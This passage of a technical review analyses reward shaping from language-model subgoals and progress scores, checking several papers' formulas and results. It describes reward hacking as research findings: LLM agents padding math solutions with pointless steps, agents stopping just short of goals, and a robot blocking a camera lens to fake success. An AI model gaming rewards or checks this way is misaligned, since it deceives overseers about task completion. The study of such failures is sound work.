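With γ = 0.99, this takes about 68 steps after the second subgoal but only about 8 after the eleventh. An agent that needs longer to find the next subgoal can therefore learn at first to avoid the later stages. Müller and colleagues replaced k/K with bᵏ/bᴷ, which with b = 32 gives the agent about 344 steps to find the next subgoal at every stage. They ran each method ten times.

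| Task and plan | No plan | Φ = k/K | Φ = 32ᵏ/32ᴷ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household, any key allowed | reliable in 40% of runs | reliable | reliable, and faster |
| Household, ten useless steps added | reliable in 40% of runs | no success | best of all methods |
| Crafting, impossible order | no success | one run, late and unreliable | all runs reliable after 150,000 steps |

When the plan included ten useless steps, the simple potential did worse than no plan, although it leaves the optimal policies unchanged. The exponential potential worked with every plan tested. Another method, which learns a separate policy for each subgoal, never solved the crafting task because it needs a plan that the agent can carry out, whereas an agent trained with reward shaping can skip a step it can't complete.

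With the exponential potential, completing the first of 15 subgoals raises Φ by less than 10⁻²⁰. That is enough for a table of Q-values that starts at zero, because any positive number is larger than zero, but it is probably too small for a neural network to learn from.

### Plans written by language models

Bhambri, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2024), in *Extracting Heuristics from Large Language Models for Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, compared plans at two levels of detail. In small grid worlds, they asked four language models for every move. Without help, the models produced a valid plan in only 2 of the 12 combinations of model and task, both in an empty room. Even with a verifier, a program that rejects impossible moves and prompts the model to try again, only GPT-3.5 solved the DoorKey task.

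In three larger tasks, they asked the models only for subgoals, either as a whole plan or one at a time with a verifier. For two of the models, the table gives the average percentage of subgoals their plans reached over three runs.

| Task | Claude Haiku, whole plan | Claude Haiku, with verifier | Llama 3 8B, whole plan | Llama 3 8B, with verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household | 100 | 47 | 73 | 20 |
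| Mario | 100 | 100 | 100 | 67 |
| Minecraft | 100 | 75 | 67 | 50 |

The verifier made these plans worse or left them unchanged. Bhambri and colleagues suspect that writing a whole plan at once is easier for some models than choosing one step at a time.

They then used the plans to shape the rewards of reinforcement learning agents, with five runs per setting. Complete plans made of single moves sped up learning most in DoorKey, less in a room with lava, and not at all in the empty room. Incomplete plans of this kind helped little. In the larger tasks, agents learned faster with a plan that reached only one of the four or five subgoals than with no plan, and much faster with a complete plan.

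Only one of the two shaping rewards has the potential-based form that the theorem requires. For plans made of single moves, the experiments used look-back advice with the correct discount factor. For subgoals, the potential is the number completed, and the paper gives the shaping reward as Φ(s′) − Φ(s), which omits the discount factor even though the agents discount with γ = 0.99. If the agent can't undo a subgoal, this reward is a bonus of 1 for each subgoal completed.

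Such a bonus can make a useless subgoal worth a detour. Suppose the goal is 30 steps away, and the plan wrongly includes a subgoal 10 steps away that lengthens the whole trip to 50 steps. Going straight to the goal returns 0.75. The detour returns 0.91 for the subgoal and 0.61 for the goal, or 1.52 in all. If the program sets the final potential to zero, the detour still returns 0.91 in total, more than the direct route. With the exact potential form, the direct route is better, at 0.75 against 0.61.

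The experiments were unlikely to reveal this problem because every subgoal in the larger tasks was necessary. The missing γ matters more when the plan is likely to contain mistakes.

### Progress within a subtask

Counting completed subgoals gives the agent no guidance between them. *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) therefore also measures progress within each subtask. In response to a single request, GPT-4o writes the plan, a function that determines the current subtask from the state, and a progress function. The progress function adds the number of completed subtasks to a fraction between 0 and 1 for progress on the current one. An agent halfway through the third subtask should have Φ = 2.5.

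The method, PRM4RL, gives the agent a shaping reward of γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) and adds a bonus whenever the new state meets the task's definition of success. The bonus is the base reward, and the shaping preserves the policies that are optimal under it. The agent also receives an embedding of the current subtask's name, such as "grasp object".

Zhang and colleagues tested PRM4RL on ten tasks in Meta-World and five in ManiSkill, another robot simulator, with five runs each. It did better than the other methods on nearly all of them. In two of the hardest tasks, taking an object out of a hole and standing a peg upright, it succeeded in almost 100% of attempts, while the other methods stayed below 15%. The other methods included Text2Reward, which has a language model write the reward for the whole task at once.

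Their proof repeats the 1999 argument. It assumes that Φ depends only on the state, and it doesn't deal with the final potential. They also conclude from Wiewiora's equivalence that the shaping speeds up learning, but a poor potential can slow it down.

The paper prints a progress function for picking up an object and moving it to a goal, and this function has several faults:

- While the gripper approaches the object, the code divides its distance by an "initial distance" that it also computes from the gripper's current position. The ratio is always 1, so Φ stays at 0 until the gripper is within 30 cm.
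- During grasping, progress rises with the height of the gripper, whether or not the gripper holds anything.
- While the robot carries the object, the code divides the remaining distance to the goal by the distance the object has moved from its start. An object that has moved 1 cm and is 30 cm from the goal gets Φ = −27.
- When the object arrives, Φ is 1.0, although it can be close to 3 just before.

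The object's starting position doesn't change during an episode, so this Φ is still a function of the state. The faults therefore don't change which policies are optimal as long as the final potential is zero, but they could make learning very hard. Lifting the object would at first reduce the agent's reward by about 28. If the object stops 7 cm from the goal after moving 30 cm, Φ is 2.77, and the step that completes the task then gives a reward of 0.99 − 2.77 = −1.78 before the success bonus.

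Zhang and colleagues also tested using the progress value directly as the reward, a comparison missing from most of this research. Performance dropped significantly. The success rate rose at first and then fell, while the reward per episode kept increasing, which is typical of reward hacking.

The last fault in the printed code would produce this pattern. An agent that holds the object just short of the goal gets a reward of 2.77 per step, which gives a discounted return of about 277 in a long task with γ = 0.99. An agent that finishes gets 1 per step, or about 100 in total. The agent therefore gets a higher return by learning to stop just short of the goal.

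This is good evidence that the same code can be harmful as a reward and useful as a potential. However, the direct version also appears to have replaced the success bonus, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the potential form from that of having a base reward. Adding the bonus to the direct progress reward would have separated them.

### Shaped rewards for recorded data

An agent can also learn entirely from recorded episodes, without trying anything out itself. This is called offline reinforcement learning. A potential can't guide exploration in this setting, but it can help the agent work out which recorded actions led towards the goal. Gu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *STO-RL*, ask a language model, usually ChatGPT 5.0, for an ordered list of subgoals and a function that assigns each state to a stage k from 1 to K. The potential is

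Φ(s, t) = −(t/T) × (1/k),

where t is the current step and T is the time limit. It falls as time passes and rises when the agent reaches a later stage. The program adds γΦ(s′, t + 1) − Φ(s, t) to every recorded reward before training starts. Since the potential's formula never changes, the data contain no outdated shaping rewards.

The agents learned from 1,000 recorded episodes per task, using implicit Q-learning (IQL). In two simple grid worlds, STO-RL and three other methods all found the shortest path, and STO-RL needed the fewest training iterations. The table gives success rates in percent over 100 trials in two mazes where the agent steers a ball.

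| Method | U-shaped maze | Medium maze |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded episodes | 49 | 51 |
| IQL | 24 | 17 |
| Imitation with the same subgoals | 21 | 58 |
| Hierarchical IQL | 47 | 38 |
| STO-RL | 68 | 55 |

STO-RL is IQL with shaped rewards, so the shaping accounts for the rises from 24% to 68% and from 17% to 55%. Imitation did slightly better in the medium maze but took longer routes. Gu and colleagues also tried subgoals from four language models in that maze. The subgoals from ChatGPT 5.0 and DeepSeek-R1 included dead ends, but the agents still performed competitively.

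The theory is less convincing. Gu and colleagues prove that when γ > (T − 1)/T, a shorter successful episode always has a higher shaped return than a longer one. The shaping itself could not favour shorter episodes if the final potential were zero, but STO-RL keeps the final potential in the return. This reduces the return by γⁿ × n/(TK) for a success after n steps, and by γᵀ/k for an episode that runs out of time in stage k.

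In a maze where actions have deterministic outcomes, this does no harm, because the shortest route to the goal is still best. When outcomes are random, it can change the optimal policy. Suppose γ = 0.991 and T = 100, as in the grid worlds, with a four-stage plan. Route A reaches the goal in 20 steps half of the time and otherwise gets stuck in stage 1. Route B reaches it in 20 steps 40% of the time and otherwise gets stuck in stage 4. Under the base reward, route A has the higher expected return, 0.42 to 0.34. With the leftover terms, route B has the higher expected return, 0.26 to 0.20, if the learner treats the time limit as the end of the task.

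The potential also depends on the time, but the ball's state contains only its position and velocity. With the same γ and T, moving from stage 1 to stage 2 earns 0.05 at step 10 and 0.45 at step 90. If the recorded episodes reach one doorway early and another late, a learner without the time in its state will rate the late doorway higher. Adding the time to the state would remove this distortion.

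### When the subgoal changes

*Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* proposes a system in which one prompt asks a language model for a plan and another asks how close the agent is to completing the current subgoal g, on a scale from 0 to 1. The potential Φ(s, g) is this score times a positive constant c. According to the paper, the optimal policies stay the same for any bounded score, however wrong it is. The shaping reward is

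F = γΦ(s′, g) − Φ(s, g).

Both terms use the same subgoal g, even when the agent completes g on this step and moves to a new subgoal g′. The paper's formal definition of the task lets the subgoal change from g to g′ but leaves g′ out of the shaping reward. The printed algorithm also leaves out g′, because it computes the reward before it checks whether the agent has completed the subgoal.

On the next step, the program subtracts Φ(s′, g′), although it added Φ(s′, g) on arrival. The discounted sum of the shaping rewards is therefore

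−Φ(s₀, g₀) + Σ γᵗ⁺¹[Φ(sₜ₊₁, gₜ) − Φ(sₜ₊₁, gₜ₊₁)],

plus the usual term for the final state. The sum over t is zero only if the subgoal never changes or both subgoals get the same score. When the agent completes a subgoal, the old one typically scores close to 1 and the new one close to 0. The difference is a completion bonus of about c, and later steps don't take it back.

The agent can collect this bonus more than once if the planner repeats the subgoal. The system replans at regular intervals and can also replan when the agent takes too long. If the agent picks up a key, collects the bonus and drops the key, the next plan will probably begin with "pick up the key". That subgoal is correct, since the agent no longer has the key.

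The paper's test task is small enough to work this out exactly. It has three states, s₀, s₁ and s₂, and the episode ends in s₂. Moving forward takes the agent from s₀ to s₁ and then to s₂, with a reward of 1 for the last move. The other action, "stay", gives a reward of −0.1 and returns the agent to s₀, even from s₁. The discount factor is 0.9.

Suppose we add the subgoals "reach s₁" and "reach s₂", with a new plan every two steps. Let c = 1, and let the model give a score of 1 for "reach s₁" in s₁ and 0 otherwise.

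| Behaviour | Base reward only | Same subgoal in both terms | New subgoal in the arrival term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go forward to s₂ | 0.90 | 1.80 | 0.90 |
| Go to s₁ and back for ever | −0.47 | 4.26 | −0.47 |

With the paper's formula, the optimal policy never finishes the task. This happens for any c above about 0.36, with correct scores and a sensible planner. The last column uses the corrected shaping reward

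F = γΦ(s′, g′) − Φ(s, g),

which treats the state and the subgoal together as one larger state. The original theorem then applies, however the planner chooses its subgoals.

The correction can penalize the agent for completing a subgoal. If the agent's score is 0.9 on the old subgoal and starts at 0.1 on the new one, completing the old subgoal earns a shaping reward of 0.99 × 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.80 with γ = 0.99. The optimal policy stays the same, but the agent at first learns that completing subgoals is bad. A better potential adds the number of completed subgoals to the current score, as PRM4RL does. If there are four subgoals and this sum is divided by four, completing the first raises the potential from 0.9/4 to 1.1/4.

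### What the paper's own tests cover

The paper checks its claim by computing the optimal policy in the three-state task for four potentials, one of which has values up to 20 times the base reward. Going forward remains optimal under all four. But these potentials involve no subgoals, so the check can't detect the error described above.

The results also show that the final potential was not always zero. The shaped return for going forward is 0.9 + 0.81Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₀). When the potential is 1 everywhere, the paper reports a return of 0.71, which is 0.9 + 0.81 − 1. If the final potential had been zero, the return would have been 0.9 − 1 = −0.10.

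A sufficiently negative final potential would have changed the optimal policy. Below about −1.70, going to s₁ and back forever beats finishing, and below about −2.35, so does staying in s₀ forever. The language model's scores are never negative, so they can't cause this failure. A positive final potential only makes finishing more attractive, and finishing is already optimal here, so the check would have come out the same for any final score the system allows. But in a task with a right and a wrong ending, such as the two-drawer task, a positive final potential can make the wrong ending optimal.

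The paper also reports a small training experiment in DoorKey without the shaping, because scoring the states would have taken about two model calls per step, or weeks of computing on the available hardware. The agent received only the text of its current subgoal from Qwen 2.5 14B. After 30,000 steps, it succeeded in 9.3% of episodes, compared with 28.1% for an agent without a plan. With three runs each, the uncertainty intervals overlap, and neither agent had enough training to learn the task.

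The program never marked a subgoal as complete, because it looked for phrases such as "pick up" or "unlock the door", while the model wrote subgoals such as "Move down to reach the wall". The agent was therefore stuck on the first subgoal of each plan. In a separate test on 20 Minigrid tasks, the same model's plans covered 54.8% of the subgoals in hand-written plans. The model's plans had 8 subgoals on average, compared with about 3.6 in the hand-written ones, and about 5 of the 8 matched no hand-written subgoal.

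If shaping had been on, a subgoal that never advances would have hidden the error in the formula almost completely, because the subgoal would have changed only when the system made a new plan. Fixing the completion check would have exposed the error. PRM4RL avoids the mismatch in wording because the language model writes the subtasks and their completion conditions in the same piece of code.

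## Progress potentials for training language-model agents

The learner can also be a language model. Such an agent reads a description of its situation, writes some reasoning and a command such as "go to shelf 1", and receives a new description. A task may take dozens of these steps, and the base reward usually depends only on whether the agent succeeds. Several groups therefore use a second model to score the intermediate steps.

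### Credit for whole attempts

A common way to train such agents is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024. It doesn't learn a value function. The agent makes a group of attempts at the same task, and the program computes an advantage for each attempt:

advantage = (return − group mean) / group standard deviation.

Training then makes every action in an attempt more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Suppose two of eight attempts succeed and get a reward of 1, while the rest get 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so every action in a successful attempt gets an advantage of 1.73 and every action in a failed one gets −0.58. If an agent washed the right mug but put it in the wrong cabinet, training makes it less likely to wash the mug. If all eight attempts fail, the formula gives 0/0, as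 *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) points out, and the agent learns nothing from the group.

Exact potential-based shaping doesn't help when training subtracts the group's mean from each episode's return. If the final potential is zero, the intermediate potentials cancel and shaping adds the same −Φ(s₀) to every return in the group, so subtracting the mean removes it. To benefit from a potential, a designer has to compute returns for single steps or give up the exact cancellation.

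### World Potential Model

Zhao, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *World Potential Model*, did both. They first tested whether ordinary pretrained models can recognise progress. Seven open models were shown records of two partial attempts at the same task and asked which had made more progress. The tasks came from ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, and ScienceWorld, a text game about school science. The correct answers came from a planning program in ALFWorld and from the game's own partial scores in ScienceWorld. The models averaged 92.5% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. The ALFWorld test left out pairs with nearly equal progress, which made it easier.

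Zhao and colleagues score progress by milestones instead of fitting a score to such comparisons. A model reads the task description and one successful expert attempt, lists 4 to 10 intermediate milestones, and gives each a number between 0 and 1. In one example, finding the cup is worth 0.10, picking it up 0.25, and carrying it to the sink 0.40. During training, an evaluator reads the agent's record, but not the expert attempt, and picks the milestone that best describes that record, and Φ is that milestone's number.

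Picking the right milestone is harder than comparing two attempts. The seven models picked correctly in 74.7% of cases on average, compared with 15% to 20% by chance. Qwen3-VL-32B, the evaluator used for training, was correct in 86.7% of cases in ALFWorld and 70.0% in ScienceWorld.

The shaping reward has the usual form, γΦ(x′) − Φ(x), where x is the agent's record so far and γ = 0.99. But the program discounts the rewards by γρ, where ρ is a number between 0 and 1. This is a deliberate mismatch between the two discount factors. The return from step t is then

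discounted base reward − Φ(xₜ) + γ(1 − ρ)[Φ(xₜ₊₁) + γρΦ(xₜ₊₂) + (γρ)²Φ(xₜ₊₃) + …] + a final term.

The brackets contain the potentials of all states between the first and the last. At ρ = 1, the factor 1 − ρ is zero and these potentials cancel, as in the 1999 theorem. When ρ is below 1, they stay in the return, so the agent gets a higher return for making progress early and keeping it. For example, two attempts of three steps might both end at Φ = 1, with one reaching it on the first step and staying there while the other remains at zero until the last step. Without discounting by γ, the return of the early attempt is higher by 1 − ρ², or about 0.1 with ρ = 0.95, the value used in all the experiments.

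Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that this is not the policy-invariant construction. Setting ρ to 1 would not fully restore the guarantee in their code, because a failed attempt keeps its last potential instead of having it set to zero.

They compared the method with GRPO on three agents, giving a reward of 10 for success. Each agent made eight attempts per task, with at most 30 actions per attempt. The table shows success rates in percent on new tasks, averaged over three runs.

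| Agent | Environment | Before training | GRPO | World Potential Model | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | ALFWorld | 10.9 | 53.9 | 60.5 | 6.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | ScienceWorld | 8.6 | 51.6 | 55.4 | 3.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | ALFWorld | 15.6 | 68.7 | 72.1 | 3.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | ScienceWorld | 13.3 | 66.4 | 74.7 | 8.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | ALFWorld | 22.7 | 48.4 | 53.6 | 5.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | ScienceWorld | 19.5 | 43.0 | 46.1 | 3.1 |

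The paper does not report the spread between runs, but six gains out of six are unlikely to be luck. Their cause is less clear, because the new method also gives each action its own advantage, whereas GRPO gives one to the whole attempt. A run with ρ = 1 would have shown how much of the gain came from the potentials left in the return. The milestones also contain information from a successful expert attempt at each training task, which the GRPO agents never had. It would have been fairer to compare against an agent that first imitated those attempts.

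### Dividing by the standard deviation

Zhao and colleagues compute an advantage for each step by subtracting the mean of all step returns in the group and dividing by their standard deviation. Subtracting a constant preserves the guarantee, and so would dividing by a fixed positive number, at least for a single task. With many tasks, the division changes how much weight each task gets, which matters if the agent can't learn them all equally well.

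But the standard deviation σ depends on what the agent did. At ρ = 1, the return from step t contains −Φ(xₜ), which the action at step t can't influence, so this term adds nothing to the policy gradient on average. Dividing by σ turns the term into −Φ(xₜ)/σ, which may no longer average to zero, because the action can influence σ through the states it leads to. The resulting error should be small in large groups, but the classical proof doesn't cover this case.

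A bigger problem arises when every attempt fails. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) shows that if the shaping rewards account for most of the differences within such a group, their weight cancels out of GRPO's advantages. Suppose four failed attempts have a shaped return of 0.40 and four have 0.41. Their advantages are −1 and +1, the same as if four attempts had failed and four had earned the full reward of 10. Making the shaping reward a hundred times smaller doesn't change these advantages, until the differences are so small that the constant in GRPO's denominator dominates.

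A mistaken score therefore has the most influence on tasks that the agent never solves, which are also the tasks where it most needs guidance. Once one attempt succeeds, the reward of 10 dominates the standard deviation and the mistake matters much less. According to *From Absolute to Relative* (2026), some implementations leave out the division, so a difference of 0.01 stays small. Training may then be less stable, since *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) reports repeated findings that the division stabilises it.

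### Padding answers with easy steps

In mathematical reasoning, the steps are lines of a solution, and a model that scores them is called a process reward model. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes such models as a direct application of potential-based shaping that preserves the optimal policy. This is true only if the reward is a difference between scores in the right form. The simplest method instead uses the score itself as the reward at every step, and *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) reports the effects of doing so.

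A Qwen2-1.5B agent learned with PPO from a reward for correct answers plus a score between 0 and 1 for each step. It soon began to add short, pointless steps such as "Step ready", and eventually steps consisting of a single word or emoji. One solution earned a return of 146, although a correct answer was worth 5.

The scoring model's training helps explain this. Another model continued each partial solution eight times, and the solution's last step counted as correct if any continuation reached the right answer. A model can usually still reach the right answer after a pointless line is added to a good solution, so by this definition the line should get a high score. The score measures how promising a partial solution is, which makes it a reasonable potential but a poor bonus.

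Gao and colleagues tried two remedies. Clip subtracts a threshold η from each score and replaces positive results with zero:

reward = min(score − η, 0).

Most steps then get no reward and bad ones get a negative one, so padding can't raise the return. But a model can now avoid penalties by writing fewer steps. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) lists using too few steps as a known form of reward hacking.

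Delta rewards each step with its score minus the next step's score, except that the second-to-last step gets its full score and the last step gets only the reward for a correct answer. From any step before the last, the rewards add up to that step's score plus the reward for the answer, however many steps follow.

Delta resembles potential-based shaping but has the opposite sign. PPO credits a step only with rewards from that point on. When those rewards are summed, the term that remains is the step's own score, whereas with a potential it would be the score before the step, which the step can't change. The matching deduction goes to the previous step, so it doesn't reduce the credit for the step that earned the score. With weights of 5 for a correct answer and 1 for the scores, a step that scores 0.5 higher increases the expected reward as long as it lowers the chance of a correct answer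 by less than 10 percentage points.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers on MATH, a set of competition problems, when the model always picks its most probable next word and when it samples at random. Each run made five passes (epochs) through the training questions.

| Reward | Most probable | Sampled |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 24.9 | 16.8 |
| Correct answer only | 30.6 | 27.1 |
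| With step scores, after epoch 1 | 11.2 | 14.7 |
| With normalised step scores, after epoch 2 | 29.7 | 27.1 |
| With normalised step scores, after epoch 5 | 12.4 | 12.8 |
| With Clip | 30.3 | 28.4 |
| With Delta | 30.7 | 28.0 |
| With Clip and Delta | 31.4 | 28.2 |

Both remedies prevented the collapse that using the step scores directly could cause, while normalising the scores only delayed it. The gain over rewarding correct answers alone was small. Across six models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters, Clip and Delta together added 0.4 to 1.8 points on MATH when answers were sampled. When the models always chose the most probable word, one did slightly worse.

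### Progress scores for agents

Two papers from 2025 call their method AgentPRM. In *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents*, Choudhury (2025) trained a network to predict how well an ALFWorld attempt will end after a given action. The agent, Llama 3.2 3B, then learned to prefer actions with better predicted outcomes. The agent's success rate rose from 64.9% to 88.1% over three rounds of retraining both the network and the agent.

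Choudhury also measured reward hacking. With a network trained on 10,000 attempts, the agent's success rate peaked at 82% and then fell to 70%, while the predicted score kept rising. Training several networks on different parts of the data did not reveal the problem, because all their scores rose too.

In another experiment, the training target for the network was an equal mix of the usual prediction and

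r + γV(s′) − V(s),

where V is the value function of an existing agent with a success rate of 65%. This is the base reward plus an exact potential-based term. But the new agent, like the block-moving agent of Misra and colleagues, learned to maximise only the score of each single step, so the terms had no chance to cancel. Training was much steadier with the mix and reached 82%, whereas without it success first dropped from 64% to 32%. Some of that stability probably came from extra data, as V was based on 70,000 attempts.

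*AgentPRM* (Xi, Liao and colleagues, 2025) used differences in progress to train the evaluator instead of the agent. The evaluator predicts both the chance of success after each action and the change in that chance since the previous action. Leaving out the second prediction gave worse results when the evaluator selected among candidate actions or attempts. For reinforcement learning, however, the agent received only the evaluator's score at the final step. Padding an attempt with extra steps therefore adds no reward, but a wrong ending that the evaluator scores as highly as a right one gets the same reward.

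*ProgRM* (2025) trains an agent to operate the WikiHow app on a phone, rewarding it at each step for the increase in its estimated progress since the previous step. To label progress, a program compares successful attempts at the same task and extracts the actions they share, in order. An attempt that has completed three of four shared actions has a progress of 0.75. A model trained on these labels then estimates the progress at each new state.

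The method has no separate base reward, and the difference omits the discount factor, although the agent discounts with γ = 0.9. The agent therefore learns to maximise the score, including its errors, as with VIP. Some agents gave an article a thumbs-down when instructed to give a thumbs-up, and the model sometimes gave this a high score. On 150 test tasks, agents succeeded in 59.3% with the model's progress labels and in 58.7% with a model that judges only the outcome, a difference of one task. Labels from the app's built-in milestones raised the rate to 62.0%, so better labels helped more than switching from outcomes to progress. Longer training with the milestone labels raised the rate to 67.3%.

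Rewarding the increase in progress over the last three steps instead of the last one lowered success from 62.0% to 54.0%. With the three-step window, the agent is rewarded for the same gain three times, and two of those rewards may go to actions that contributed nothing.

### How far ρ can fall

Lowering ρ gives the agent a stronger signal about progress but also increases the return it can get from wrong scores. Suppose the agent can either move in one step to a wrong state that the evaluator scores at 0.9 and stay there until the limit of 30 actions, or finish the task on step 20, with a score of zero until then. With the reward of 10 for success and the final potentials that Zhao and colleagues used, the returns from the start are as follows.

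| ρ | Stay in the wrong state | Finish on step 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 9.08 |
| 0.95 | 0.77 | 3.43 |
| 0.9 | 0.82 | 1.23 |
| 0.8 | 0.86 | 0.13 |

At 0.95, finishing is clearly better only because the success reward is large. With a success reward of 1, finishing would return 0.62, less than staying in the wrong state.

Staying becomes only slightly more attractive as ρ falls. The order reverses mainly because the program also discounts the base reward by γρ, so at ρ = 0.8 the success reward of 10 is worth 0.12 at the start. A designer could avoid this by discounting the base reward by γ alone and using ρ only for the shaping rewards. Delta similarly gives every step the full reward for a correct answer, along with that step's own score.

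Zhao and colleagues did not test other values of ρ or report whether scores and success diverged during training, so their results don't show how quickly hacking grows as ρ falls. Choudhury's measurement is the closest evidence. At ρ = 0, an agent judges each action only by its immediate effect on the score and the base reward, much as Choudhury's agent did when its success rate fell. But Choudhury's agent learned from a network trained on a limited set of attempts, and its new behaviour may have led to situations those attempts didn't cover. A general-purpose evaluator with fixed milestones could fail less often, or in different places. Training the same agent with several values of ρ, while recording its scores and success rate, would show how much each gain in signal reduces safety.

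## What the potential form protects against and what it does not

If a model's mistakes reach the agent only through an exact potential, they can't make a bad policy optimal, provided that the base reward is sound, the code preserves the cancellation, and training reaches an optimal policy. Müller and Kudenko make a broader claim, that VLM-PBRS is "inherently resilient against reward hacking" and that label quality affects only how much experience the agent needs. They are right about the labels, but the base reward in their experiments came from a simulator that has the exact position of every object. Where success is harder to check, the base reward can contain errors, and no potential can correct them.

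### Reversed rankings

A formal definition of reward hacking comes from Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They call two reward functions hackable if these rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. If J₁ and J₂ are the expected returns under the two rewards, some policies π and π′ then satisfy

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

Suppose J₁ measures what the designer wants and J₂ is what the agent optimises. If switching from policy π′ to π raises J₂ but lowers J₁, the switch looks like progress but makes the behaviour worse. In one of their examples, a robot should clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, which all matter equally. If its reward counts only the attic, cleaning the attic alone scores 1 and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, although cleaning two rooms is twice as good.

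An exact potential shifts every policy's expected return by the same amount, so the shaped reward and the base reward rank all policies the same way, including the imperfect policies that the agent goes through during training.

Potential-based shaping is almost the only kind that leaves no reversed pair. Skalse and colleagues prove that, over all policies that depend only on the current state, two rewards avoid reversed pairs only if they rank every policy alike or one of them gives every policy the same return. In a finite task with γ below 1 where every state is reachable, the rewards that give every policy the same return are exactly the potential-based ones, so the only exceptions are shaping rewards that rescale the base reward or cancel it out.

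A bonus can fail this test even if it leaves the best policy ranked first. Suppose three policies return 3, 2 and 1, and a bonus adds 1.5 to the last. An agent that moves from the second policy to the third gains 0.5 in shaped return but loses 1 in base return. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is strict, since an agent may never come across the reversed pair. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses a looser definition, under which a reward is hackable if its optimal policy has a lower base return than some reference policy, such as typical human driving. With the second policy as the reference, the shaped reward in this example is not hackable, because its optimal policy is still the first.

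Under both definitions, adding an exact potential does not change how the base reward relates to the designer's real goal. If the agent could hack the base reward before, it still can.

In *BAMDP Shaping*, Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024) extend the theory to potentials that depend on what the agent has learned so far, such as how much of a building it has explored. They prove that such potentials can't cause reward hacking in meta-reinforcement learning, where an agent practises on many tasks to learn new ones quickly. In ordinary reinforcement learning, they prove that a potential of this kind resists hacking if it is bounded and never falls. Such a potential eventually levels off, after which the agent gets practically the same shaping reward whatever it does.

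### A faulty base reward

Suppose a camera-based checker gives a robot a reward of 1 and ends the episode when it registers an open drawer. Opening the drawer takes 10 steps, but the robot can falsely trigger the checker in 3 steps by holding its gripper in front of the lens. Skalse and colleagues cite a real case of this kind, in which a robot placed itself between the camera and the object it was supposed to grasp. With γ = 0.9, the return is 0.81 for blocking the lens and 0.387 for opening the drawer. Every potential subtracts the same Φ(s₀) from both returns, so blocking the lens stays ahead by 0.423.

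This is true even if the model that supplies the potential detects the exploit. Suppose it gives a score of −10 to the state just before the gripper covers the lens, and 0 to every other state. The robot receives −9 for entering that state, or −8.1 after discounting. The next step ends the episode, where the potential is zero, so the robot receives +10, which is +8.1 after discounting and cancels the penalty. The penalty may discourage the robot early in training, but the exploit remains optimal.

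A direct penalty doesn't have this limitation. If the program subtracts 0.6 whenever the model flags a success as fake, the exploit returns 0.81 × 0.4 = 0.324, which is less than the honest route returns. Any penalty above about 0.52 is enough to make the honest route better. But the model may also flag a real success. The table compares the two designs when the 3-step route is an exploit and when it is a legitimate shortcut. In both cases, the model never flags the 10-step route.

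| 3-step route | Model's verdict | Optimal with a potential | Optimal with a penalty of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit | fake | 3 steps | 10 steps |
| Exploit | real | 3 steps | 3 steps |
| Legitimate | fake | 3 steps | 10 steps |
| Legitimate | real | 3 steps | 3 steps |

The potential always leaves the 3-step route ranked first, so it blocks the model's correct advice in the first row as well as its mistake in the third. Which design is better depends on how often the checker and the model are each wrong and how much harm each kind of error does.

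*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) shows how much an unrestricted correction can achieve on four tasks with known faults in the reward. In one, a fleet of self-driving cars gets a reward for the average speed on a motorway and learns to block the on-ramp so that no other cars can merge. In another, an agent should water tomatoes, but all the tomatoes look watered to it whenever it visits the sprinkler.

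Their method, Preference-Based Reward Repair, trains a policy on the faulty reward and pairs its trajectories with those of a reference policy. A judge picks the better trajectory in each pair. The method learns a correction g(s, a, s′) from these choices, adds it to the original reward, and repeats the process. Training discourages any correction where the original reward already ranks a pair correctly. Where it doesn't, training favors lowering the reward of the worse trajectory over raising that of the better one, because most known cases of reward hacking come from rewards that are too high.

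Within the number of comparisons tested, the method matched or beat every alternative, including learning a new reward from scratch, and outperformed the reference policy on all four tasks. If g had been limited to differences of a potential, blocking the on-ramp would have stayed optimal, so no amount of feedback could have repaired the rewards.

The judge in these tests was a program that based its choices on the true reward, with some random errors, so the results don't show that a language model could do the same job. Training for longer on the repaired reward also eventually made the policy worse in a task that involved giving insulin to a patient.

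### An optimum that training never reaches

In a corridor of 20 steps with a wall at the start and a goal at the end, an agent that has not yet found the goal moves at random, and a potential makes it favour one direction. If the agent moves into the wall, it stays where it is.

| Chance of stepping towards the goal | Average steps to reach it |
|---|---|
| 2 in 3 | 57 |
| 1 in 2 | 420 |
| 1 in 3 | 6,291,390 |

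The good potential shortens the time to first success by a factor of about 7, and the bad one lengthens it by a factor of about 15,000. Within a million steps, the agent with the bad potential has about a 15% chance of reaching the goal. Walking to the goal is optimal in all three cases.

The example exaggerates the danger because it holds the bias fixed. An agent that updates its values gradually learns that the wrong direction does not lead to the goal. In the test of VLM-PBRS with every label reversed, agents still learned the task. Whether an agent corrects the bias in time depends on how far away the goal is and how well the agent explores.

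This failure also differs from the usual reward hacking, because the agent does badly even by the shaped reward it is optimising. With γ = 0.99, staying in the corridor forever would give the misled agent a shaped return of −Φ(s₀), while reaching the goal in 20 steps would give it 0.99¹⁹ − Φ(s₀), or 0.83 more. The base return stays at zero, so a designer who records it can see that something is wrong.

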